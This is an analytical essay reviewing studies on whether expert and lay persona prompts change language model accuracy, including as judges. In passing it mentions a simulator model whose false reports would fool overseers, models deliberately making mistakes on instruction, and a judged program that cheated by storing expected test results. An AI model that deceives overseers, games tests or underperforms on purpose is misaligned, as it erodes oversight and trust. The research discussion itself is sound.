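The control prompt isn't always neutral. For most of their models, Zheng and colleagues put the role in the system prompt and gave the control no system prompt, so the two conditions differed in both the role and the presence of a system prompt. If a product's system prompt already includes "You are a helpful assistant", the control has a persona too. They also found that "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which suggests that being the expert isn't what matters, though the difference was small.

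Adjusting for answer length can also hide a persona effect. Ji and colleagues found that personas tended to make models include more unsupported statistics, institutions and other specifics, but the increase disappeared when they adjusted for length. If a persona makes answers longer, and longer answers contain more unsupported claims, the persona still causes the increase. Adjusting for length shows how the effect comes about, while the unadjusted figure is closer to what a user would experience.

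### When failure counts as evidence

Even a large, well-controlled experiment covers only the prompts that someone thought to try. Gwern argued in 2020 that one failed prompt proves little, because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Gwern compares this to an IQ test, which is hard to do well on by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

An exchange from that year shows why this seemed plausible. A user had GPT-3 play Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. As Hawking, GPT-3 answered eight. It then wrote the user's next line itself, correcting Hawking and giving the right answer, three.

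One correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a guess, so it doesn't prove that the model knows the answer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking each question repeatedly and requiring consistent success. A random guesser gets at least six out of ten tries right on a five-option question only about 0.6% of the time, although that still produces about 15 false positives over 2,410 questions. The options should also be shuffled between tries, because a model that favours option B will otherwise be consistently right whenever B is the answer.

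A wrong answer to a clear question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, but it is better evidence of that for a post-trained model than it was for GPT-3. GPT-3 was a base model and often failed because it mistook a question for the start of some other kind of text. A post-trained model rarely makes that mistake. It could still have the knowledge and answer wrongly, because post-training may have taught it to give the answer that human raters would expect.

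Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks some piece of knowledge if each prompt had a good chance of bringing it out. Suppose there is an even chance that the model has the knowledge and that, if it does, each prompt has an independent 20% chance of bringing it out. After ten failures, the chance that the model has the knowledge falls to about 10%. If each prompt had only a 1% chance of working, it would fall only to about 47%.

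The failures also need to be independent, but the 162 roles are all variations on one idea. If naming one profession doesn't bring out a model's knowledge, naming another is hardly more likely to. The persona experiments are fairly good evidence that personas are a poor way to elicit knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge isn't there. Failures would be stronger evidence of missing knowledge if they came from methods that work in different ways, such as worked examples and votes over many attempts, and if those methods had already brought out knowledge that researchers knew a model had.

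## Personas given to models that act as judges

In most persona studies, the model answers questions itself. A model can also act as a judge, reading someone else's answer or argument and deciding whether it's right. Studies of judges bear more directly on the hope that a sentence in the prompt could replace a fallible simulated judge with a wiser one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that GPT-4o judged claims about COVID-19 much more accurately when it had a persona. But the personas were ordinary members of the public rather than experts, and about half of them believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

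### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. For each claim, two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The debaters could cite reliable and unreliable web pages. The judge couldn't look anything up, but could question both sides between rounds before giving a verdict.

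They first tried this with human judges. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and 51 of them judged 448 debates. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. Each persona prompt gave GPT-4o one participant's profile, including age, education, politics and religion, along with that person's answers to 13 yes-or-no questions about COVID-19. In one version, the debaters also saw the profile and could tailor their arguments to it.

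| Judge | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| Humans | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The gain didn't depend on the debaters knowing the persona, since accuracy was only 1.2 points lower when they didn't.

The precision of the 8.7-point gain over the default judge is harder to estimate. If all 448 debates were independent, the margin of error would be about 5.7 points. But the debates covered only 121 claims, so most claims came up several times. If GPT-4o always gave the same verdict on a repeated claim, there would be only 121 independent data points, and the margin would be about 11 points. The true margin is probably somewhere in between. Rahman and colleagues' significance tests for the persona judges compare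 them with humans, not with the default judge.

They also ran AI judges on 184 claims about climate change, to see whether their findings held in another field. These tests compared stronger and weaker judges, advisers and debaters, and debates again gave steadier results than a single adviser. But they don't report testing personas on the climate claims, so the evidence for the persona gain comes from one topic and one judge model.

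### What the personas changed

Rahman and colleagues were in effect comparing an expert persona with ordinary ones. The default prompt told GPT-4o that it was "an expert judge", while the persona prompt told it that it was, for example, a middle-aged man from a rural area who distrusts vaccines. The ordinary personas did better, which is the opposite of what the simulator idea predicts. If GPT-4o had faithfully imitated the people described, it would have been right about 70% of the time, as they were.

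It doesn't seem to have imitated them very closely. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% of the time with that person's profile. Some agreement is inevitable when two judges are both usually right. If their errors were unrelated, the default judge and the humans would agree on

0.698 × 0.701 + 0.302 × 0.299 ≈ 58%

of the claims, and the more accurate persona judge would agree with them on about 61%. The default judge therefore agreed with people about 10 points more than its accuracy alone would produce, and the persona judge only about 5 points more. The profiles did help GPT-4o match people who had heard from a single adviser, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

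The transcripts also suggest that the imitation was shallow. One human sceptic, after an adviser had played down the risk from air conditioning, replied "that is good to hear, i think the spread of covid was over rated". When GPT-4o had a sceptic's profile, it asked the debaters what thresholds virologists use to decide whether two viruses are genetically similar. (It still got that one wrong, accepting the false claim that the COVID-19 virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins.)

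GPT-4o's accuracy might have risen just as much without the persona, because the persona prompt also added rules for judging. It told the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with both a highlighted key point and a link, to note important claims that lacked proper evidence, and to consider how well each debater had criticised the other's evidence. It also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. The default prompt asked the judge to examine sources and look for logical flaws, but it didn't include these rules.

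The rules could have made the judge pay closer attention to the arguments. In one debate, GPT-4o had to decide whether pro-vaccine groups on Facebook were smaller than anti-vaccine ones. One debater kept talking about influence and growth, and the judge twice asked for a direct comparison of size before correctly rejecting the claim. The persona prompt called for this sort of questioning, but the default prompt encouraged it too. One transcript can't show which prompt produced more of it.

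The persona might also have changed how readily the judge answered "true". Suppose the default judge accepts 96% of true claims but also 56% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 70% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgments, it could reach about 79% by answering "true" less often, without getting any better at telling true claims from false ones. The default judge would have to be strongly biased towards "true", so I doubt that this accounts for the whole gain. But the published accuracies combine true and false claims, so I can't rule it out.

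There is good evidence that longer prompts can cause shifts like this. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very hard questions. Accuracy stayed near 96% with short and long prompts, but the share of mistakes that involved accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the short prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. The judges could see the correct answers and made few mistakes, so the shift hardly affected their accuracy. It could matter much more on contested claims, where judges are wrong 30% of the time.

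The examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted more answers when most of the worked examples in its prompt had "yes" verdicts. Examples with mostly "no" verdicts had no matching effect in the other direction. The personas in the COVID-19 study each contained 13 yes-or-no answers, which might also have influenced the judge, although they were statements of belief rather than examples of verdicts.

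Whatever the cause, the gain suggests that the model was judging less accurately than it could by default, since the same model probably judged more accurately with a different prompt. The gain is poor evidence that a prompt can bring out a wiser judge.

### Matching a person and judging correctly

Predicting a person's verdicts is a different skill from reaching correct ones. If a person is right 70% of the time, a perfect simulation of them will also be right 70% of the time. A judge that is always right will agree with that person only 70% of the time, so it would look like a worse simulation than one that copied the person's mistakes.

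Several studies of judge personas measure only how closely a model's judgments match a person's. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who read two replies to a conversation and said which was more helpful or less harmful, or that they had no preference. The annotators then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. The researchers gave four models examples of one annotator's judgments, sometimes with these explanations or a log of clicks, and asked them to predict that annotator's choices on new conversations.

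Their recommended set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken explanations. It raised the share of choices the model predicted correctly by 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness. Averaged over all models and kinds of example, the gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The click logs often made predictions worse.

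Some of the improvement came from learning about the individual. Scores were 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 higher on helpfulness with examples from the annotator being predicted than with examples from other annotators. But the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that annotator's most common choice. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the choice correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three options at random.

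This study has no answer key, and many of the conversations may have no correct answer. The 9.9-point gain means the model became better at predicting one person's preferences. Its judgment of facts may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), even the most powerful model tested matched people's own choices only 72.5% of the time on average when given their written profiles. Guessing would have matched 50%. When the judges were highly confident, agreement rose to about 80%. These results are useful for predicting what a particular user would like, but they are weak evidence on whether a persona makes a model more truthful.

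The distinction also matters for oversight, because the human simulator in the diamond example would do very well on a test of agreement. Simulating ordinary judges better would only make its false reports more persuasive.

### Expert and lay judges

The obvious experiment would have the same model judge answers known to be right or wrong, once with an expert persona and once with a lay persona, keeping the instructions otherwise identical. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to do quite this, though a few come close.

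*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared a model's verdicts with those of specialists and lay users in dietetics and mental health. Replacing a standard persona with an expert one lowered the model's agreement with lay users from 80% to 76% in both fields, and raised its agreement with the specialists. If the specialists were right more often than the lay users, which seems likely, the expert persona probably made the model a slightly better judge. But the study compared its verdicts with people's opinions, not with a set of correct answers.

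*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used small open models to judge other models' solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 verdicts for each prompt. The judges could see the correct answer, so the study mostly tested their ability to check solutions rather than their knowledge. The six personas described styles of judging, such as strict, lenient or focused on logic, and none was a layperson.

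| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, quick verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, quick verdict | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, quick verdict | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, quick verdict | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, with reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The personas hardly affected the two strongest judges. Weaker judges could lose more than ten points, as Llama did when told to be lenient and Phi-4-mini did when told to be strict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a weak judge told to be lenient accepts any reasonable attempt, and that one told to be strict doubts correct answers.

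All six personas improved Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The strict and lenient personas both helped even though they asked for opposite things, so it's hard to see how the content of the personas could be responsible. Having extra instructions in the prompt may have been enough, and the same may be true of GPT-4o and the COVID-19 claims. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before its verdict, no persona changed its accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

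Ordinary personas don't reliably improve judgment either. In *Persuasion at Play* (2025), models with demographic personas judged whether news claims were true. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between demographic groups, and humans were right more often on average. Rahman and colleagues found that persona judges were right more often than humans, but their judges had heard a debate and had rules for weighing the evidence.

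### Changing how the model judges

If the instructions had more effect than the persona in the COVID-19 study, changing the instructions alone should also help. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. The judge has to pick the objectively better answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

The plain prompt asked for a verdict and nothing else, and Claude was right 64.6% of the time. Morandi then changed the procedure in steps:

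1. Claude explained the topic in simple terms for someone unfamiliar with it, looked for gaps in the explanation, and then gave a verdict. Accuracy rose to 74.0%.
2. Claude did this ten times and the majority verdict won. Accuracy rose to 77.7%.
3. Instead of a vote, Claude read all ten attempts as a "critical researcher" and gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose to 78.6%.

In one pair, the question was about when American courts allow evidence of a person's character. With the plain prompt, Claude chose the wrong answer, apparently because that answer ended more confidently. When Claude had to explain the rule first, it chose the right answer in seven of the ten attempts.

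The third step, the only one that gave Claude a professional role, added just 0.9 points, or three questions. Even that gain is uncertain, because Morandi also reports that the critic and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs and that the critic was right on 18 of them, which should have put it 12 questions ahead. The first step brought most of the overall improvement, and its effect is much too large to be chance. The effect appeared again in three further runs on 100 of the pairs, where average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.6%.

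It isn't clear that teaching caused much of the gain. With the plain prompt, Claude wrote about 5 tokens per pair, so it had no room to reason. With the teaching instructions, it wrote about 480. Morandi also tried a simple request to think step by step and found the teaching version 3 to 7 points better, but on only 50 questions, so the difference was two to four answers. A preliminary test also suggested that about 3 points of the 9.4-point gain came from asking for the verdict in a fixed format that a program could read.

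More reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge, either. Laddha and colleagues compared one-word verdicts with reasoned ones in 13 small models. On general tasks, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning, and Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. But on mathematics, 8 of the 13 did better with one-word verdicts, perhaps because they only had to check whether the final number matched.

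Of the five accuracies, D was 64.6% for this judge and E was at least 78.6%. So the ceiling explanation is false for Claude 3.7 Sonnet *with that default prompt*, since the model could judge better than it did. However, most people who ask a model to compare two answers don't forbid it to explain itself. With ordinary reasoning, D might be closer to 74%, and the gap between D and E would shrink to about five points. Morandi tested only one model on one benchmark, and newer models often reason before they answer without any special prompt.

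Morandi also read the 75 pairs that Claude still got wrong after all three steps. In about a quarter, the right answer depended on a specific fact, such as a court decision or a date, that Claude didn't know well enough. In another quarter, one of the two answers was a program that cheated by storing the expected test results. All ten attempts missed the cheating, so voting and criticism couldn't correct the mistake.

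## The model may already answer as well as it can

According to the ceiling explanation, expert personas do little because post-training has already rewarded the model for correct answers. The model would then reply as a competent character by default, so asking it to be an expert adds little.

The invented mixture of writers described earlier makes the argument more exact. In that mixture,

persona effect = (experts' share with the persona − experts' share by default) × (experts' accuracy − everyone else's accuracy)

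In the earlier example, the second bracket was 40 points and the persona added 28, because the experts' share started at only 10%. But if post-training has raised the experts' default share to 95%, even a persona that removed every non-expert would add only 2 points. A persona that cut the experts' share back to 10% would subtract 34 points.

If this explanation is right, personas should help base models more than their post-trained versions, and they should lower a post-trained model's accuracy more easily than they raise it. D, P, E and I should also be nearly equal, because worked examples, voting and probes would find nothing more. Some evidence already counts against this last prediction, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged answers much better when Morandi changed the procedure it followed.

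### From correct answers to a competent character

Base models have no particular tendency to be right. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

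Post-training helps with this. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT by training it on example answers and human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most versions of InstructGPT showed a small but significant improvement on these questions without being told to be truthful.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues found that this kind of training can carry over from one subject to another. They trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. On 164 other questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, even though the facts in the two sets were unrelated. Training on a quarter of the questions worked about as well as training on all of them, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help.

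Their explanation is that reliable sources resemble one another, for instance by writing formally. A model can therefore represent them as one group, and a little training is enough to make it answer like a member of that group. They tested this on a tiny model trained only on equations by invented writers. For each arithmetic operator, a writer used either the right or the wrong meaning. The model could extend a writer's truthfulness to new operators only if the data contained a group of consistently truthful writers.

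This is good support for the idea that rewarding some correct answers can produce a generally more truthful character. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may have partly learned to say no. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the same training raised its score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered the score to 31%.

The experiment also shows that post-training doesn't ensure that a model answers as well as it can. Alpaca was already an assistant, and its default answers on TruthfulQA were far worse than those it could produce. Putting twenty true answers in the prompt, with no further training, also made it substantially more truthful. Today's assistants have had much more post-training, so they are probably closer to their best, but I wouldn't assume they reach it on every subject, particularly where the human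 raters share a misconception.

### The assistant character inside the model

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already produce, the base model should contain traces of that character. Lu and colleagues, who found the default assistant close to consultants and reviewers, tested this. They took the direction that separates the assistant from other roles in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the activations of the base versions. When the base models then completed "My job is to", they more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

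Two other studies are consistent with this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, and that post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits were expressed. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up traits from third-person stories about human characters who resembled them, even though the stories never mentioned the assistant.

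So the assistant seems to be a character built from material that was in the model before post-training, but it isn't necessarily the most knowledgeable character available. In all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, "generalist" was among the roles most similar to the default assistant, and in Gemma, "specialist" was too.

Training can also change a model's character while barely changing its accuracy. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes models trained to prefer "Feeling" or "Thinking" answers on a personality questionnaire. One model's share of Feeling answers rose from 63% to 83% or fell to 39%, depending on the training. Across the models and tests, 22 of 24 changes in accuracy were smaller than 1.2 percentage points.

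Lu and colleagues also limited how far activations could drift from the assistant's usual range. This cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for general knowledge or mathematics, so the default character is at least compatible with a model's normal performance. But exam questions rarely move a model out of its default character, so the limit may rarely have taken effect on those tests. A more informative test would be to push a model's activations from "novice" towards "expert" and see whether it gets more questions right.

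### Base models and their post-trained versions

The most direct test would be to give the same expert persona to a base model and its post-trained version and compare the gains in accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the existing evidence is indirect and mixed.

Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3. With one that encouraged truthful answers, 58% of its answers were true, compared with 94% for a human participant. However, they counted "no comment" as true, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt significantly affected how many answers were true, but not how many were both true and informative. Encouraging the base model to be truthful seems to have made it decline more questions without answering more of them correctly.

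A good prompt did help GPT-3 with ordinary requests. Raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. The prompt gave GPT-3 part of the improvement that post-training gave InstructGPT. But it was much more than a persona, and the raters were judging overall quality.

A web address is closer to a persona, because it hints at who wrote the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared two small base models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text usually preceded by its web address. Adding a suitable address before test questions, such as an invented one for a fact quiz, raised the first model's average score by 0.1 points and the second's by 0.5.

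Without worked examples in the prompt, the effects on the second model were larger:

| Test | No address | Trivia site | 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 69.6% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 43.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 48.4% | 52.4% | 47.8% |

On three of the four tests, the trivia site improved the model's answers more than 4chan, an anonymous message board, worsened them. We would expect this if the model doesn't yet answer like an expert by default. But this was one small model, and it had learned what web addresses signify from billions of words of text. The ordinary base model gained almost nothing, which is some evidence against the idea that any base model can gain a lot from a hint about the writer.

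Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did give the same personas to seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, but they asked about opinions, decisions and social judgments. They changed one persona attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the logit margin, the difference between the scores a model gives to two possible answers. After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model.

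So base models don't always respond more to personas. Part of the increase may come from greater confidence, because a model that gives more extreme scores to every answer will also show larger changes in the logit margin. But the changes were uneven. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

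These questions had no correct answers, so they can't show whether an expert persona would improve accuracy. But the results make it less likely that post-trained models simply ignore personas, which would explain the weak effect. If a persona changes a model's opinions but not which physics questions it gets right, the model has probably taken the persona into account but either has no better answers to give or can't access them.

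In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes models worse at sounding like a variety of people. They tested how well seven pairs of base and post-trained models predicted a person's next reply in a conversation. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted them much less well. This fits the idea that post-training concentrates the mixture on one kind of speaker. It doesn't contradict the results on opinions, because a post-trained model may follow an explicit persona well but be worse at inferring a speaker's identity from the conversation.

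If personas raised accuracy in base models but had no effect after post-training, that still wouldn't show that post-trained models already answer as well as they can. Post-training might have made the default answer the model's best one, or it might have trained the model to give a certain kind of answer whether or not it was the best one it had. The second possibility belongs to the unexpressed-knowledge explanation.

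### Why accuracy falls more easily than it rises

Personas seem to lower accuracy more readily than they raise it. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), expert personas did better in their own field than experts from other fields, but generally no better than the model with no persona. The most specialised experts were an exception, beating the model with no persona in three of four subject groups. Hu and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy on MMLU.

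The largest differences come from Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They had seven models answer 100 grade-school maths problems as middle-school students who were good or bad at maths, and averaged three runs. In one version, the model then reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the student's level better.

| Model | No persona | Good student | Bad student | Bad student, revised |
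|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The bad-student persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 28.7 points and Claude's by 25.0, and after revision Claude scored 72 points below its default. The good-student persona never moved a model's score more than 5.6 points from its default, even when the prompt included a worked example. Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that models lean towards high performance by default, as the ceiling explanation predicts.

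Part of this asymmetry arises because four of the seven models scored above 96% without a persona, so they had almost no room to improve. The other three had more room, and it's fairer to compare their gains and losses as shares of the points they could have gained or lost. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12% of the available points as a good student and lost 38% of its points as a bad one. Llama-3.1-70B gained 29% and lost 13%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 9% and lost 2%, so only Llama-3.1-8B lost a larger share than it gained. This comparison is rough because the gains are only two or three questions out of a hundred.

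Llama-3.1-8B's 5.6-point gain is about as large as the margin of error for 100 questions. The good-student prompt also called for detailed explanations, while the plain prompt called only for an answer, so Llama may have done better because it wrote out more of its reasoning.

A more serious problem is that the bad-student prompt told models to "make realistic mistakes" and to label them. A model can get a sum wrong on purpose even though it can't acquire knowledge on request. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly but stores the answers to 90%. An expert persona might fail to bring out the other 20%, while an instruction to make mistakes could easily lower the score to 40%. A model at its ceiling would show the same asymmetry, so the drop is consistent with both the ceiling explanation and the unexpressed-knowledge explanation.

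The effect mostly disappears without explicit instructions to fail. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues first tried a single sentence describing a student as above or below average in maths, the two versions produced identical outputs. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, each step in a persona's level of education changed accuracy by less than a point.

Claude's results look much more like acting than simulated ignorance. Its score as a bad student fell from 74% to 27% when it had a chance to make its answers fit the role better. When the prompt also gave the student a racial background, Claude scored between 88% and 91% in the same set-up for all three backgrounds tested. If Claude had really lost access to its arithmetic, describing the student as Hispanic wouldn't have restored it. More likely, the extra detail distracted Claude from the instruction to fail.

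Several models made a mistake in character and then corrected it before giving the final answer. This was especially common with o1, a model trained to reason at length. When o1 played a good student and a bad student, its responses differed clearly in style (GPT-4o rated the contrast at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3), but its accuracy stayed at 99%.

Models that play people from the past also seem to retain their knowledge. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. They had it assert a false claim the character would have believed, for instance that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by these claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the character would also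 have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. Probes also showed little change in what the model represented as true.

Models sometimes use knowledge that the character they are playing lacks. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a character who can't understand a remark in Spanish, played by a model that can. When asked what the speakers said, the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in a warehouse. Most replies from the 11 open-weight models used information that the character couldn't have, even though most of the models could correctly say what the character perceived. Most of the proprietary models withheld such information.

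A low score under a persona therefore mainly measures how well the model can play the role. It shows that the model can vary how much of its knowledge appears in an answer, but not that the default answer uses all of that knowledge.

### How good the best answer is

A model can score 30% and still be at its ceiling, so the ceiling explanation does not imply that the model's best answers are good.

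If Joshi and colleagues are right, an assistant becomes truthful by answering like a group of generally reliable sources. On questions that people often get wrong, those sources may share a mistake, so the assistant could give its best judgment and still be wrong. An expert persona would then repeat the mistake in a more authoritative tone.

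## The model may know no more than typical writers

A language model learns from what people wrote, and most people who write about a subject aren't authorities on it. According to the missing-knowledge explanation, a persona can't add knowledge the model didn't learn. If a model has learned only what typical writers know about nutrition, asking it to answer as a leading nutritionist will produce those writers' idea of how a leading nutritionist sounds. That would fit the open-ended tests, where personas often added depth and technical vocabulary but didn't clearly improve accuracy.

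But a model trained on many writers could know more than a typical one in several ways. Take a question about a rare side effect of a drug:

- A few specialists may know the answer and have written about it. The model could have learned it from them, and a specialist persona might bring it out.
- Many doctors may have unreliable opinions, with errors that differ from doctor to doctor. The most common opinion can then be more reliable than any one doctor's. A specialist persona might not help, because it asks for one person's opinion.
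- Nobody may know the answer. The model would have to work it out, and imitating a specialist wouldn't be enough, because the specialist doesn't know either.

If the missing-knowledge explanation is right, the model does none of these things on the questions where personas fail.

### What predicting text requires

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model trained on human text could become smarter than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. With very large primes, the multiplication is still easy but the factoring is practically impossible.

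The same is true of less artificial text. Scientists only have to report how their experiment turned out, while a model has to predict it. Even predicting mistakes can take more skill than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing someone she knows so well that she can guess which errors the person will make, though she isn't as error-prone herself.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, agreed that prediction has no ceiling at the human level, but replied that the training objective alone doesn't determine what a model learns. A model's most useful reasoning might serve to predict what people would say, or it might consist of predicting what people would say. He suggested comparing a model's direct predictions of how a news story turns out with the forecasts it reaches by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step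 by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways.

According to a comment in the same discussion, the difficulty of the task is weak evidence of what the model can do. If players of rock paper scissors saw their opponent's next move in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a player who wins only a third of the time has learned nothing about codes, since random play would do as well.

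So Yudkowsky's argument shows that a model could come to know more than the writers it learned from, but not that any particular model does. In 2021, nost already held a similar view of the training task. *larger language models may disappoint you* described much of predicting text as "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". Yet nost forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

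### Learning from the right writers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested when a model can outperform every one of its sources. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about invented people and places, so it couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else. In one set of tests, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model recalled almost all the facts correctly.

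For two writers, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues proved that this requires the following quantity to be positive, averaged over the questions:

(a's accuracy − b's accuracy) × (a's share of the writing − b's share)

In other words, whoever knows more about a subject has to write more of the text about it. This suggests another reason why personas have little effect. If tax lawyers write most of the detailed text about tax law, a detailed question about tax law already leads the model to answer as they would, and "You are a tax lawyer" adds little. The persona should matter more on subjects where non-experts write most of the text, though it would then have to counteract the influence of a lot of bad text.

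### Pooling many writers

The second way to outperform one's sources is to combine them. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

The gain from voting depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, the majority of eleven is right 70% of the time, no more often than one judge. Or a misconception might mislead every judge on 20% of the questions, while on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions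 that most people get wrong. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of eleven has only a 25% chance.

Lowering a language model's temperature can have an effect similar to this vote, without any special prompt. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely option when it picks each next word. At a temperature of 1, a model that predicts 70% of writers would answer yes will output yes 70% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 70:30 to 49:9, so it outputs yes about 84% of the time. Near zero, it almost always outputs the most popular answer.

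Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model that exactly copies its writers' mixture of answers can't beat the best writer, assuming they all answer the same kinds of question equally often. Lowering the temperature can take it past the best writer. In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, a model trained on 100 simulated experts, who each knew just 20% of the facts, got more than 80% right. Experts who knew a fact gave the same answer, while the others' errors were scattered. Abreu and colleagues deliberately made the errors independent, whereas real writers often share misconceptions.

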